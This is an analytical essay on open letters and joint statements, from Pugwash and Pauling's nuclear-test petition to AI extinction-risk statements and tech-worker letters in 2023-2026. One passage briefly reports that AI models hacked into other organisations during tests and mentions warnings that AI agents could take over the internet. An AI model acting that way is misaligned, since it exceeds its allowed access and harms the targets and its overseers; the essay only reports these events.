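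Adenauer invited several of the signers to talks within days. He still won an absolute majority that September, and in March 1958 parliament voted to equip the army with weapons that could carry nuclear warheads. West Germany never built its own bomb, but it had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make one, so the signers' pledge was never really tested. Russell again invited Hahn to the first Pugwash conference, according to a catalogue entry for his letter (BRACERS, *Record Detail for 132337*, 2020), but no German scientist took part.

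In May 1957 the American chemist Linus Pauling, who had signed Russell's manifesto, began circulating an appeal for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. He wanted a large number of signatures. The following January he and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, gave the United Nations the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists from over 40 countries.

Pauling's appeal was partly about the health risks of fallout, the radioactive material that a nuclear test scatters. American officials had been playing down these risks. The number of signatures showed the public that a great many scientists were unwilling to accept official reassurances, and it showed each worried scientist that others shared her concern. It could not establish how many people fallout would harm, because many of the signers were not experts on radiation.

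In 1960 a US Senate subcommittee demanded the names of the people who had helped Pauling collect signatures. He refused because he thought they might face reprisals. The senators already knew who had signed. They wanted the people who could organise the next petition, who would have had more to fear from exposure than those who had only signed.

### The charge of serving Moscow

The same subcommittee published a staff analysis of Pugwash in 1961. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, note that the harshest American critics called Pugwash a communist front, while Soviet hawks accused it of serving Western imperialism. More moderate Western critics thought the scientists sincere but naive.

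Some evidence supported the critics. Joliot-Curie and Burhop were active in organisations aligned with Moscow, and Burhop kept his name off the list of participants in 1957 so that the British delegation would not look too left-wing. The Soviet government briefed its scientists before conferences and saw Pugwash as a way to advance its interests. At the first session, an interpreter, Vladimir Pavlichenko, added party propaganda to Topchiev's speech until Rabinowitch, whose first language was Russian, gave the correct translation.

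Rotblat replied that the organisers saw through these attempts and resisted pressure from both sides. He later found a letter in which a British Foreign Office official complained about how hard it was to get him "to pay any attention to what we think". Rotblat was defending his own life's work, but the letter supports his account. Russell was also unlikely to be serving Moscow, since he had suggested in the late 1940s that the West threaten the Soviet Union with war. Even Joliot-Curie did not simply follow instructions. In January 1955, Soviet officials wanted him to retract his warning that a nuclear war could destroy all human life, and he was prepared to resign from the World Peace Council rather than do so.

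Moscow could try to use the appeals without controlling them, and the warnings could be accurate whatever Moscow hoped to gain. But suspicion of Soviet control affected what readers could infer from a signature. In 1950 the Soviet-backed peace movement reported that more than half a billion people had signed the Stockholm Appeal to ban nuclear weapons. Many of them lived in communist countries, where refusing could be dangerous, so the total was poor evidence of how many people agreed. The eleven signatures on the Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955 were better evidence of agreement, because the signatories had opposing politics and could all have refused.

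### What led to the test ban of 1963

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. McMaster University credits Pugwash with "a crucial role" in the negotiations but gives no evidence. Kraft and Sachse are more cautious about its role. Pugwash scientists preferred to discuss sensitive matters in person or by telephone, and many government records on nuclear policy remain secret. It is also unclear what should count as influence. A remark at a conference might reach a minister through two other people, and neither the minister nor a historian would necessarily know where it began.

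One idea's influence on the test-ban talks is fairly easy to trace. The United States wanted to send inspectors to the Soviet Union to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, but Soviet leaders regarded such visits as a cover for spying. At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists jointly suggested sealed automatic recording stations, or "black boxes", which would reduce the need for visits. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy offering to accept three. The two governments still could not agree on the number of inspections, so they left underground tests out of the treaty, and the stations, which were Pugwash's clearest contribution, were not needed.

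Kraft and Sachse cite Kai-Henrik Barth, who thought that Pugwash had produced new ideas that shaped both the 1963 test ban treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista found some evidence in Soviet archives that Pugwash had affected Soviet policy. He considered a 1972 report by the head of the Soviet Pugwash group particularly valuable. But the report's author was trying to convince the government to keep supporting the group, so he had a reason to exaggerate its achievements.

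The American and Soviet governments were also under other strong pressures. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought them close to nuclear war. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in the months that followed. Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and allowing underground tests made it easier to win over the military because weapons development could continue. Scientists' appeals had not been enough to prevent the Soviet Union from resuming tests in September 1961, after a pause of nearly three years. By then, scientists had been meeting at Pugwash conferences for four years and Pauling had delivered his petition.

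Public fear of fallout was another pressure, and scientists clearly contributed to it. In 1954 Rotblat told BBC viewers that hydrogen bombs were relatively clean. After a Japanese colleague showed him measurements from the contaminated fishing boat, Rotblat worked out that the bomb had been extremely dirty. He published this even though the British government tried to stop him, and newspapers around the world reported it. This was a persuasion effect that came from one scientist's calculations rather than from a list of signatures.

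The evidence on later arms control also points mainly to persuasion. In the 1960s American scientists at Pugwash worked hard to convince their Soviet colleagues that missile defences were dangerous, because a side that could shoot down the other's missiles might no longer fear retaliation. By the time the two governments limited such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the Soviet participants had accepted this argument, which they had at first resisted. The governments also had other reasons for the limits, including the cost of the defences. The scientists' argument assumed that both sides would keep their weapons. Evangelista and colleagues report that Japanese Pugwash scientists, who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, dissented.

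### The laureates try again

In July 2024, 30 laureates meeting on Mainau signed a new warning, and by 25 September 104 had signed, according to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Mainau Declaration 2024 on Nuclear Weapons* (2024). That is twice as many as signed the original declaration in a year. There are now many more laureates, and organisers can reach them by email, so the larger total is weak evidence that concern has grown.

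Three laureates followed this up at the Lindau meeting in July 2026 with specific proposals to governments, including new arms control negotiations. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Renewed Warning* (2026) takes its headline from their claim that "the half-life of our civilization is 34 years", which corresponds to about a 2% chance of catastrophe a year.

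## Public statements on extinction risk from AI, 2023 to 2026

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter addressed largely to companies, whereas the scientists who warned about nuclear weapons had mostly addressed governments. The institute asked the companies to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, for six months.

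Only a few companies were training such models, so the pause needed few participants. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that the letter did not ask for a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market. But a company that stopped alone could fall behind. If each company preferred a joint pause to a race, they were in the same position as Ana and Ben, and a public letter might have helped them stop together. If each preferred to carry on while its rivals paused, they faced a prisoner's dilemma, and the letter could have helped only by changing the payoffs, for example by making regulation more likely.

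*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the pause letter gathered more than 50,000 signatures within two months, while The Guardian (2023) reported more than 30,000 that September. The difference matters little to whether a pause would happen, because almost none of the signers had a large model to stop training.

No company paused. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the institute and organised the letter, told The Guardian six months later that he had not expected it to stop the companies. He thought executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

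### Signing without agreeing

Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sent 143 emails to early signers of the letter, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Another computer scientist, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

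These signers thought companies were developing AI too fast, and they signed to persuade other people or at least get their attention. Some hoped to alert the public and others hoped to alert regulators. Alan Winfield told the students that a thousand signatures would make no difference but that regulators would.

Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". A company that wanted to slow down could point to the letter, and its rivals would know that they could do the same. He believed companies had slowed down a little but admitted that nobody could know. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that people with a chance to build human-level AI first would let a group of researchers get in their way.

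About three-quarters of the emails led to no contribution, and signers with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. The institute had also personally approached many of the early signers, and people who found the letter on their own may have agreed with more of it. But even a few signers like Vardi show that a signature on a long letter can reveal little about the signer's views. A company that expected him to defend a pause might have been badly wrong.

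### One sentence and no demand

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. The signers declared that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", as it is for pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. The statement did not mention any policy, company or deadline, so people who wanted governments to ban large models could sign it, and so could people who were building them.

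According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who headed rival companies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did professors at Chinese universities. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, and noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

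Signing together probably protected the three executives. If only one had signed, customers and legislators might have concluded that his products were unusually dangerous.

The statement was also more convincing because people from rival companies signed it, though this helped less than having both communists and anti-communists sign Russell's statement in 1955. The AI companies could all gain if people believed that AI was immensely powerful. The signatures of university researchers with no stake in the companies were better evidence that the risk was real.

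The Center for AI Safety also hoped to create common knowledge and make such worries easier to voice. Many researchers were already worried. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Like the anonymous count in the firm of 100 employees, the survey told a worried researcher roughly how common her view was but not who shared it. The statement gave her names, but because the signers had chosen to sign, she could not use the list to work out what share of the field agreed.

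Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not promised to slow down, even on condition that the others did. An executive at one company learned that his rivals would publicly compare the risk to nuclear war, but learned almost nothing about whether they would join a pause. He would have learned more if the organisers had requested action, but they would probably have lost some of their most valuable signatures.

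Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, wanted people to have the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists had before anyone built the atomic bomb. The comparison is a little awkward, since wartime secrecy kept Szilard and his colleagues from talking to the public.

### Red lines, a ban and a declaration

The organisers of later statements asked for more. On 22 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The signers wanted governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026 (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). More than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations had signed at the launch. The signers included ten Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic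 and Google DeepMind.

A deadline makes it easier to judge whether a campaign has succeeded. But the campaign needed action from governments, which had not signed. The list of signatories showed ministers that many eminent people wanted an agreement, but not whether other countries were ready to make one.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that would far surpass people at almost every mental task. The signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. Because the second condition concerns public opinion, each signature is also a little evidence that it has not been met.

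The people who built the platform for collecting these signatures want to create "widespread common knowledge of shared beliefs". They worry that a popular letter will attract fake names, so they ask signers to help check each other. Software then removes doubtful signatures and puts the names signers consider most notable at the top.

These checks make the total more trustworthy, which helps both persuasion and participation. Sorting by fame mainly helps persuasion, whereas an employee who wants to know whether her colleagues would support her needs a list sorted by employer.

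Organisations were more prominent in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), a statement about "keeping humans in charge of artificial intelligence". About 40 groups endorsed it, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. A union can call a strike, so its endorsement may be better evidence of the chances of joint action than a physicist's signature. But union leaders can endorse a declaration without asking their members, who may not know that it exists.

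### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had also worked at OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI sincerely believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

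X shows how often people have viewed, shared and liked a post, so Coxon's readers could see that he had a huge audience, much as Super Bowl viewers know that many others are watching. Almost everyone working on AI must have assumed that their colleagues had heard the news.

Other researchers soon agreed with him in public. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings that nine researchers and executives, including Coxon, made within 72 hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as people intend, replied to one of Coxon's posts about an hour and a half later. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI then replied to Hubinger that he did not know how likely extinction was, but he called the pace of development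 "frankly terrifying".

This looks like the start of a chain of followers, as in Granovetter's crowd. The people who joined in did not need persuading. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that preventing such a catastrophe had been his day job.

They also don't seem to have just learned how many colleagues agreed with them. Anna Wang of Anthropic called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, as Nolan reported. They may have learned instead that others were willing to speak in public, which would be a participation effect. But Coxon's posts also gave them an occasion to speak and a very large audience. Some may have wanted to add to his account, as Hubinger did when he wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

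The posts also suggest that the 2023 statement had not made the subject as easy to discuss as its organisers hoped. Coxon complained that executives and senior researchers still "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". Zeteo asked the researchers what had taken them so long. They may have hesitated because they were going much further than the signers had in 2023. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% can still call preventing it a global priority, and an employee takes little risk by endorsing a sentence that her chief executive has signed. Hubinger, however, was telling the public that his employer had no solution to a danger he considered fairly likely.

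Well-known experts outside the companies added their support. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. Such experts could persuade readers who knew nothing about opinion inside the companies.

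Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (*AISN #81*) that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's announcement. Attention alone is not evidence of either effect. People may follow news about a warning because they believe it, because they doubt it, or because everyone else is talking about it.

On 12 September, Amodei said that the industry needed to slow down. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported that he outlined a plan for companies and governments, and warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. He spoke days after Coxon, but he had other reasons too. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations during tests, and employees of rival companies had issued a joint statement about the pace of development.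 Coxon's posts also cannot explain why OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, supported voluntary slowdowns, because he did so two days before Coxon announced his resignation.

An executive can call for the whole industry to slow down without promising to do so alone. His rivals should not believe he would join a pause unless they think he prefers a joint pause to one that leaves his own company ahead. This is Aumann's problem again, because an executive who wanted only his rivals to stop would make the same speech.

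### A coalition against one company

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a criticism of Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the center's 2023 statement. It appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signers concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They wrote that the company warned about AI that can improve itself "yet races to build it first", and accused it of using "safety branding" to attract investors and employees while weakening its safety pledges.

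*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) counted about 430 signers by the evening of 19 November, and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 by 24 November.

Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that the center criticized Anthropic for, among other things, having dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February. A unilateral commitment is a promise to pause regardless of what rivals do. A company might drop one because it has become less cautious, or because it has decided that pausing alone would achieve little. Coxon described something like the second reason when he wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but believed no rival would act as responsibly. According to Huamani, Anthropic had recently promised steps to put safety first wherever it conflicted with speed.

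The center called its allies a "rare coalition" in its announcement. They included Tegmark and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Steven Pinker also signed. His account of public shaming fits the statement quite well, since the signers made their accusation just when investors were paying most attention to Anthropic's reputation.

Hendrycks said that the people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything". As with Russell's eleven signers, their disagreement made the statement more persuasive, because no single ideology could explain why they all signed. A few signers had founded their own AI companies and might gain if Anthropic's reputation suffered, but that could not explain why mathematicians and philosophers signed.

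The same variety makes it harder to see what the signers would do together. They urged people to "reject" what they called Anthropic's attempt to amass power. One reader might take this as a reason not to buy the shares, another to resign from the company, and a third to support a law.

Investors did not visibly reject the offering. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, the largest sum in any initial public offering. This is poor evidence that the statement failed to persuade people, because an investor could accept every accusation and still expect the company to make money. It does suggest that any effect on participation was too weak to stop the sale, though the statement appeared only a day earlier and did not explicitly ask investors to stay away.

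### Marketing, cheap signatures and distraction

A company whose leaders compare its technology to nuclear weapons is also telling investors that the technology is powerful. Coxon expected this suspicion and insisted the warnings were not "a marketing stunt". Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up his shares for a 1% better chance that humanity survives. Zeteo doubted that he and his colleagues would give up their shares when the shares made them rich. Nobody could take Thomas up on his offer, so making it cost him nothing. Coxon, however, had left his job, which is much harder to explain as marketing for his former employer. But an executive can sincerely believe a warning and also profit from it, so evidence of sincerity does not show that the warning was bad for business.

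Some people also suspect that large companies warn about extinction because they want rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. The 2023 statement contained no rules, so it could not favour anyone directly. But once everyone agrees there is a problem, a company can present its preferred law as the solution. The signers of the November 2026 statement accused Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". This suspicion applies much less to the Statement on Superintelligence, because its proposed ban would most restrict the companies closest to building superintelligence.

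Signing also requires little of the signer. Altman signed in 2023, and on 28 August 2026 his company began training a model much more powerful than any it had released, according to Nolan. He may still have meant what he signed, since someone who thinks that companies are in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely regret the race and still take part in it. His signature was therefore some evidence of what he believed but very little evidence of what he would do.

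The interviews with signers of the pause letter showed how much disagreement a shared text can hide. "Obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this," Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, told Struckman and Kupiec. He signed because he agreed with it on average. That reasoning is fair if the aim is to show that many experts are uneasy, but less convincing if the aim is joint action, because people who agree on average may still disagree about whether to stop.

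Some critics think that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. In its 2023 press release, the Center for AI Safety called it crucial to deal with both. The interviews are a better reply, because they show that many signers of the pause letter were worried about misinformation, lost jobs, the power of large companies, the treatment of workers who label training data, and the environment. Signing was a way for them to get these concerns heard.

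But the critics could answer that the public did not hear about most of the signers. Struckman and Kupiec noted that only a few famous signers, such as Tegmark and Elon Musk, received much attention, and Tegmark's main concern was extinction. To test the objection properly, researchers could randomly assign people to see either an extinction warning or something unrelated, then ask both groups how worried they are about present harms. Asking participants how many other people they think are worried would measure the participation effect in the same survey.

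### The checklist applied to two statements

The pause letter and Coxon's resignation had very different results. The table applies the earlier checklist to both.

| Question | Pause letter, March 2023 | Coxon's warning, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted afterwards? | No company paused, which supports neither effect | Researchers who already agreed spoke out, which suggests participation |
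| Which beliefs changed? | Signers hoped to change views on the risk, but their hopes are not evidence that they did | Perhaps beliefs about how many colleagues would speak in public |
| Did publicity matter? | It brought attention, which is evidence of neither effect | Probably, since researchers had already shared their fears in private |
| Did the number of signers matter? | Not for a pause, which depended on a few companies | One person was enough to start |
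| Whose names mattered? | Experts and celebrities, which suggests persuasion | Employees who could join in, though outside experts may have persuaded the public |
| What did people do? | They signed and debated, which they could also have done alone | They posted warnings, which was possible alone but may have felt safer together |
| What did a low number do? | The number was high, so there is no test | There was no published total to discourage anyone |

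The case for a participation effect in September 2026 rests on a handful of people. Zeteo looked for researchers who had warned publicly, so its list cannot show how many others read Coxon's posts and decided to say nothing, or why. Some may have disagreed with him, while others may have agreed but still thought too few colleagues would back them.

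## Open letters by technology workers, 2018 to 2026

Jacob Coxon had already resigned when he posted his warning, so Anthropic could no longer dismiss him for it. Employees who want to change their company's plans and keep their jobs have more to lose, and their risk depends on how many colleagues join them. Suppose a firm is willing to dismiss ten people, chosen at random from those who sign a letter. Each signer's chance of losing her job is 50% if 20 people sign and 5% if 200 do.

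The number of signers also matters to the firm. It can replace 20 engineers, but losing 200 might harm it more than dropping the project they object to. A letter with few names is therefore risky to sign and unlikely to work. This makes signing a coordination problem like Ana and Ben's, provided each employee would rather sign with the others than leave the signing to them.

American law removes some of the risk. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 forbids private employers to punish employees for acting together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. But it doesn't protect managers or supervisors, and protection is much less certain when employees object to a customer or how it uses a product. Employers may not dismiss people for striking for better pay, but they can permanently replace them. According to KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions*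 (2026), Silicon Valley's office workers have mostly stayed out of unions, so few have one to defend them.

The table compares five letters. The shares are approximate.

| Letter | Demand | Signers | Threat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff on Project Maven, April 2018 | End a military contract and stay out of warfare | About 4,000, or 5% of staff | None in the letter, but about a dozen people resigned | Google did not renew the contract |
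| OpenAI staff, November 2023 | The board should resign and bring back Sam Altman | Over 700 of about 770, or more than 90% | To leave for Microsoft | Altman returned within days |
| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | Protect employees who speak about risks | 13 people, only four of them then at OpenAI | None | No clear concession |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Google and OpenAI should refuse the Pentagon's terms | After two days, 0.3% of Google's staff and about 1% of OpenAI's | None | Both companies signed contracts |
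| Google staff on classified work, April 2026 | Refuse all classified military work | About 1,000 by May, or 0.5% of staff | None | Google signed anyway |

The number of signatures can be misleading without the size of the workforce. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) describes a letter in which employees warned that the company's approach to AI would do "staggering damage" to democracy, jobs and the earth. Amazon employs about 1.5 million people, so fewer than one in a thousand had signed.

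### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to withdraw from it and to promise that Google would never build technology for war. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company's leaders at first refused, then gave way as the protest grew. Google also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

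About 95% of the staff had not signed, so Google could have continued the military work. But it was competing with other companies for a small number of AI specialists, and a reputation for such work might have put some of them off. Giving way also cost Google little, since the contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first. Seeing others sign probably helped the protest grow, because employees could watch the list lengthen and discuss it on internal mailing lists. We can't tell from the outcome whether Google's leaders were more worried about the 4,000 signers or about bad publicity.

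### The threat to leave OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By Monday morning most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Roughly 500 people signed at first, and the total soon passed 700. Altman was back by Wednesday, and all but one of the directors who had removed him left the board.

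The staff could make this threat because Microsoft had given them somewhere else to work. Shortly after midnight in California on the Monday, Microsoft's chief executive said that Altman and other OpenAI employees would be joining his company. News of the staff's threat came about six and a half hours later, according to headlines collected in The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*. The letter said that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI, so an employee who carried out the threat would still have a job even if few colleagues followed her. Nobody knows how many would have left, because Altman returned before they had to choose.

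Signing was also much safer than usual, because OpenAI's senior managers, Microsoft and other investors wanted Altman back. Even Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, signed. Once nine-tenths of the staff had signed, those who had not stood out. Some employees may have signed to avoid standing out, so the total is weaker evidence of what people believed than a smaller number of signatures in a riskier protest would have been. Employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without Altman.

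Even so, the letter probably mattered. If the board had expected to lose only a few executives, it could have looked for replacements, but it could not run an AI company with 70 people. The directors and every wavering employee could see from the published total that the company might be left with that few.

### The right to warn

Only 13 people signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", published in June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two were from Google DeepMind. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the signers asked AI companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. About half of the signers were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua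 Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

Thirteen people, most of whom had already left, could not threaten to disrupt anything. They asked the companies to change the incentives for speaking out, so that the next employee with a concern would need fewer colleagues to join her before she spoke. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised them for accusing OpenAI of recklessness without giving many details. The signers had already said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, but readers who wanted evidence had to rely on the reputations of the signers and endorsers.

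OpenAI had already begun releasing former employees from agreements not to criticise it, after journalists exposed the agreements in May 2024. In 2025 California passed a law that protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks and requires those developers to provide an anonymous way to report them. The law is close to what the signers wanted, but legislators had many other reasons to pass it.

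### "We Will Not Be Divided"

By February 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill people without human oversight. Employees of Google and OpenAI feared that their own companies would allow these uses.

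Google and OpenAI employees wrote an open letter asking the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together", as quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), they said the Pentagon was playing on each company's suspicion that its rival would yield, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The next sentence of the letter, which the software developer Manton Reece (2026) quoted on his blog, gives its purpose as "to create shared understanding and solidarity".

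This is Chwe's argument applied to Google and OpenAI. If each company would refuse as long as it expected the other to refuse, the Pentagon could win by keeping each unsure what the other would do. But employees don't decide whether to sign contracts. Google's executives needed to know what Altman would do, and they could learn little about that from his employees' signatures. Altman's public statement that he supported Anthropic's limits was better evidence, but it didn't commit him to refusing.

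The letter's "only" was also too strong. A company that accepts a contract its rivals have refused gets all the business, and if it prefers that to refusing together, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. The Pentagon could then divide them even if each knew where the other stood. The Pentagon also didn't need both of them, because one company could spoil the result for all the others, as in the minimum-effort game. Elon Musk's xAI, whose staff the organisers had not asked to sign, also accepted the Pentagon's terms.

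The organisers said they had no connection with any AI company or political group. They checked that each signer currently worked at Google or OpenAI, and let them choose whether to be named. About half of the early signers stayed anonymous, which suggests they did not yet feel safe in a group of a few hundred.

The total grew quickly at first.

| Date | Google | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
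| 26 February, late afternoon in California | Over 160 | Over 40 | Over 200 |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 |
| 10 March | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | Nearly 900 |

The first row comes from Axios, the second from mr-branding (2026), in *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns*, and the third from Fortune (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* put the number of signatories at almost a thousand after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". We would expect such growth if each new name made signing safer for the next person. However, employees were also learning about the letter from news coverage, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic may have angered more of them.

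More than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking Google to adopt Anthropic's two limits, according to The Decoder. Dean had already spoken in support of Anthropic's position, so they could show him that people who worked on the technology supported him, which he might find useful in an argument with other executives.

### What OpenAI and Google did

OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon within days. Its employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

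This looks like a partial success for the staff, but the boycott gave Altman another reason to renegotiate. People also disagree about how much OpenAI originally conceded to the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that the contract seemed to rule out certain kinds of mass surveillance, but that OpenAI had published only a small portion of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and accused Altman of "straight up lies". Altman replied, apparently with Anthropic in mind, that it was "bad for society" when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who was in power. The signers had asked the companies' leaders to stand together, but within two weeks Altman and Amodei were quarrelling in public.

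Some employees of rival companies signed a brief supporting Anthropic in its court case against the Pentagon. The letter may have encouraged them to sign by showing that people at other companies would take a public position, though many of them had presumably agreed with Anthropic from the start.

Google was still negotiating in April, when its employees wrote to Pichai again. ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reported more than 560 signers, including over 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior researchers at Google DeepMind. The signers wanted Google to refuse all classified work, since employees could not find out how the military was using their models. Compliance with this demand was easier to check than compliance with the February one, because an outsider can more easily tell whether a company does classified work than how the military uses a model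 in secret.

Google signed a contract and told employees in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. The contract states that the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts said this wording did not bind the Pentagon. According to Bullock, Google must also remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. OpenAI's contract appeared not to require this.

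By then OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms. Everybody knew where the other companies stood, which helped the Pentagon. Google could say that it was only doing what its competitors did, and that refusing would expose it to serious legal and business risks. Those risks were easy to believe because the Pentagon had ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months.

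### Fewer places to talk

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Project Maven, thought the company had learned from the workers' protest against the project. She told Fortune that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and an internal social network, and that organising was now harder.

An objection posted to a department's mailing list is a public signal, like the canteen announcement, and the replies show employees which colleagues would support them. Without such a list, an employee has to approach colleagues one at a time and guess whom she can trust.

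Google also said little to its staff about the 2026 contract. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many employees did not know about the deal and some had not heard of the letter opposing it. Employees could have read about both in the press, but someone who had read about the contract could not assume that her colleagues had. As with Egypt's shrinking loaves, there was no announcement for people to react to together.

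Events at OpenAI suggest that internal channels still matter. At a meeting in May 2026, employees questioned the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, about Leading the Future, a political fund to which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes the meeting as tense. Soon afterwards the company said publicly that it did not direct the fund's activities. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe the company's internal politics. The employees had put pressure on their executives without publishing a letter, though a company gives up far less by making a statement about a political fund than by dropping a military contract.

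### Did the workers become easier to replace?

Many organisers have a simpler explanation for the failures of 2026. In the Jacobin interview *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine discuss how technology workers have lost much of their power over employers, especially because of AI. Laura Nolan made the same point about Google. Companies had cut jobs and hoped that AI would replace engineers, so a threat to resign worried them less than in 2018.

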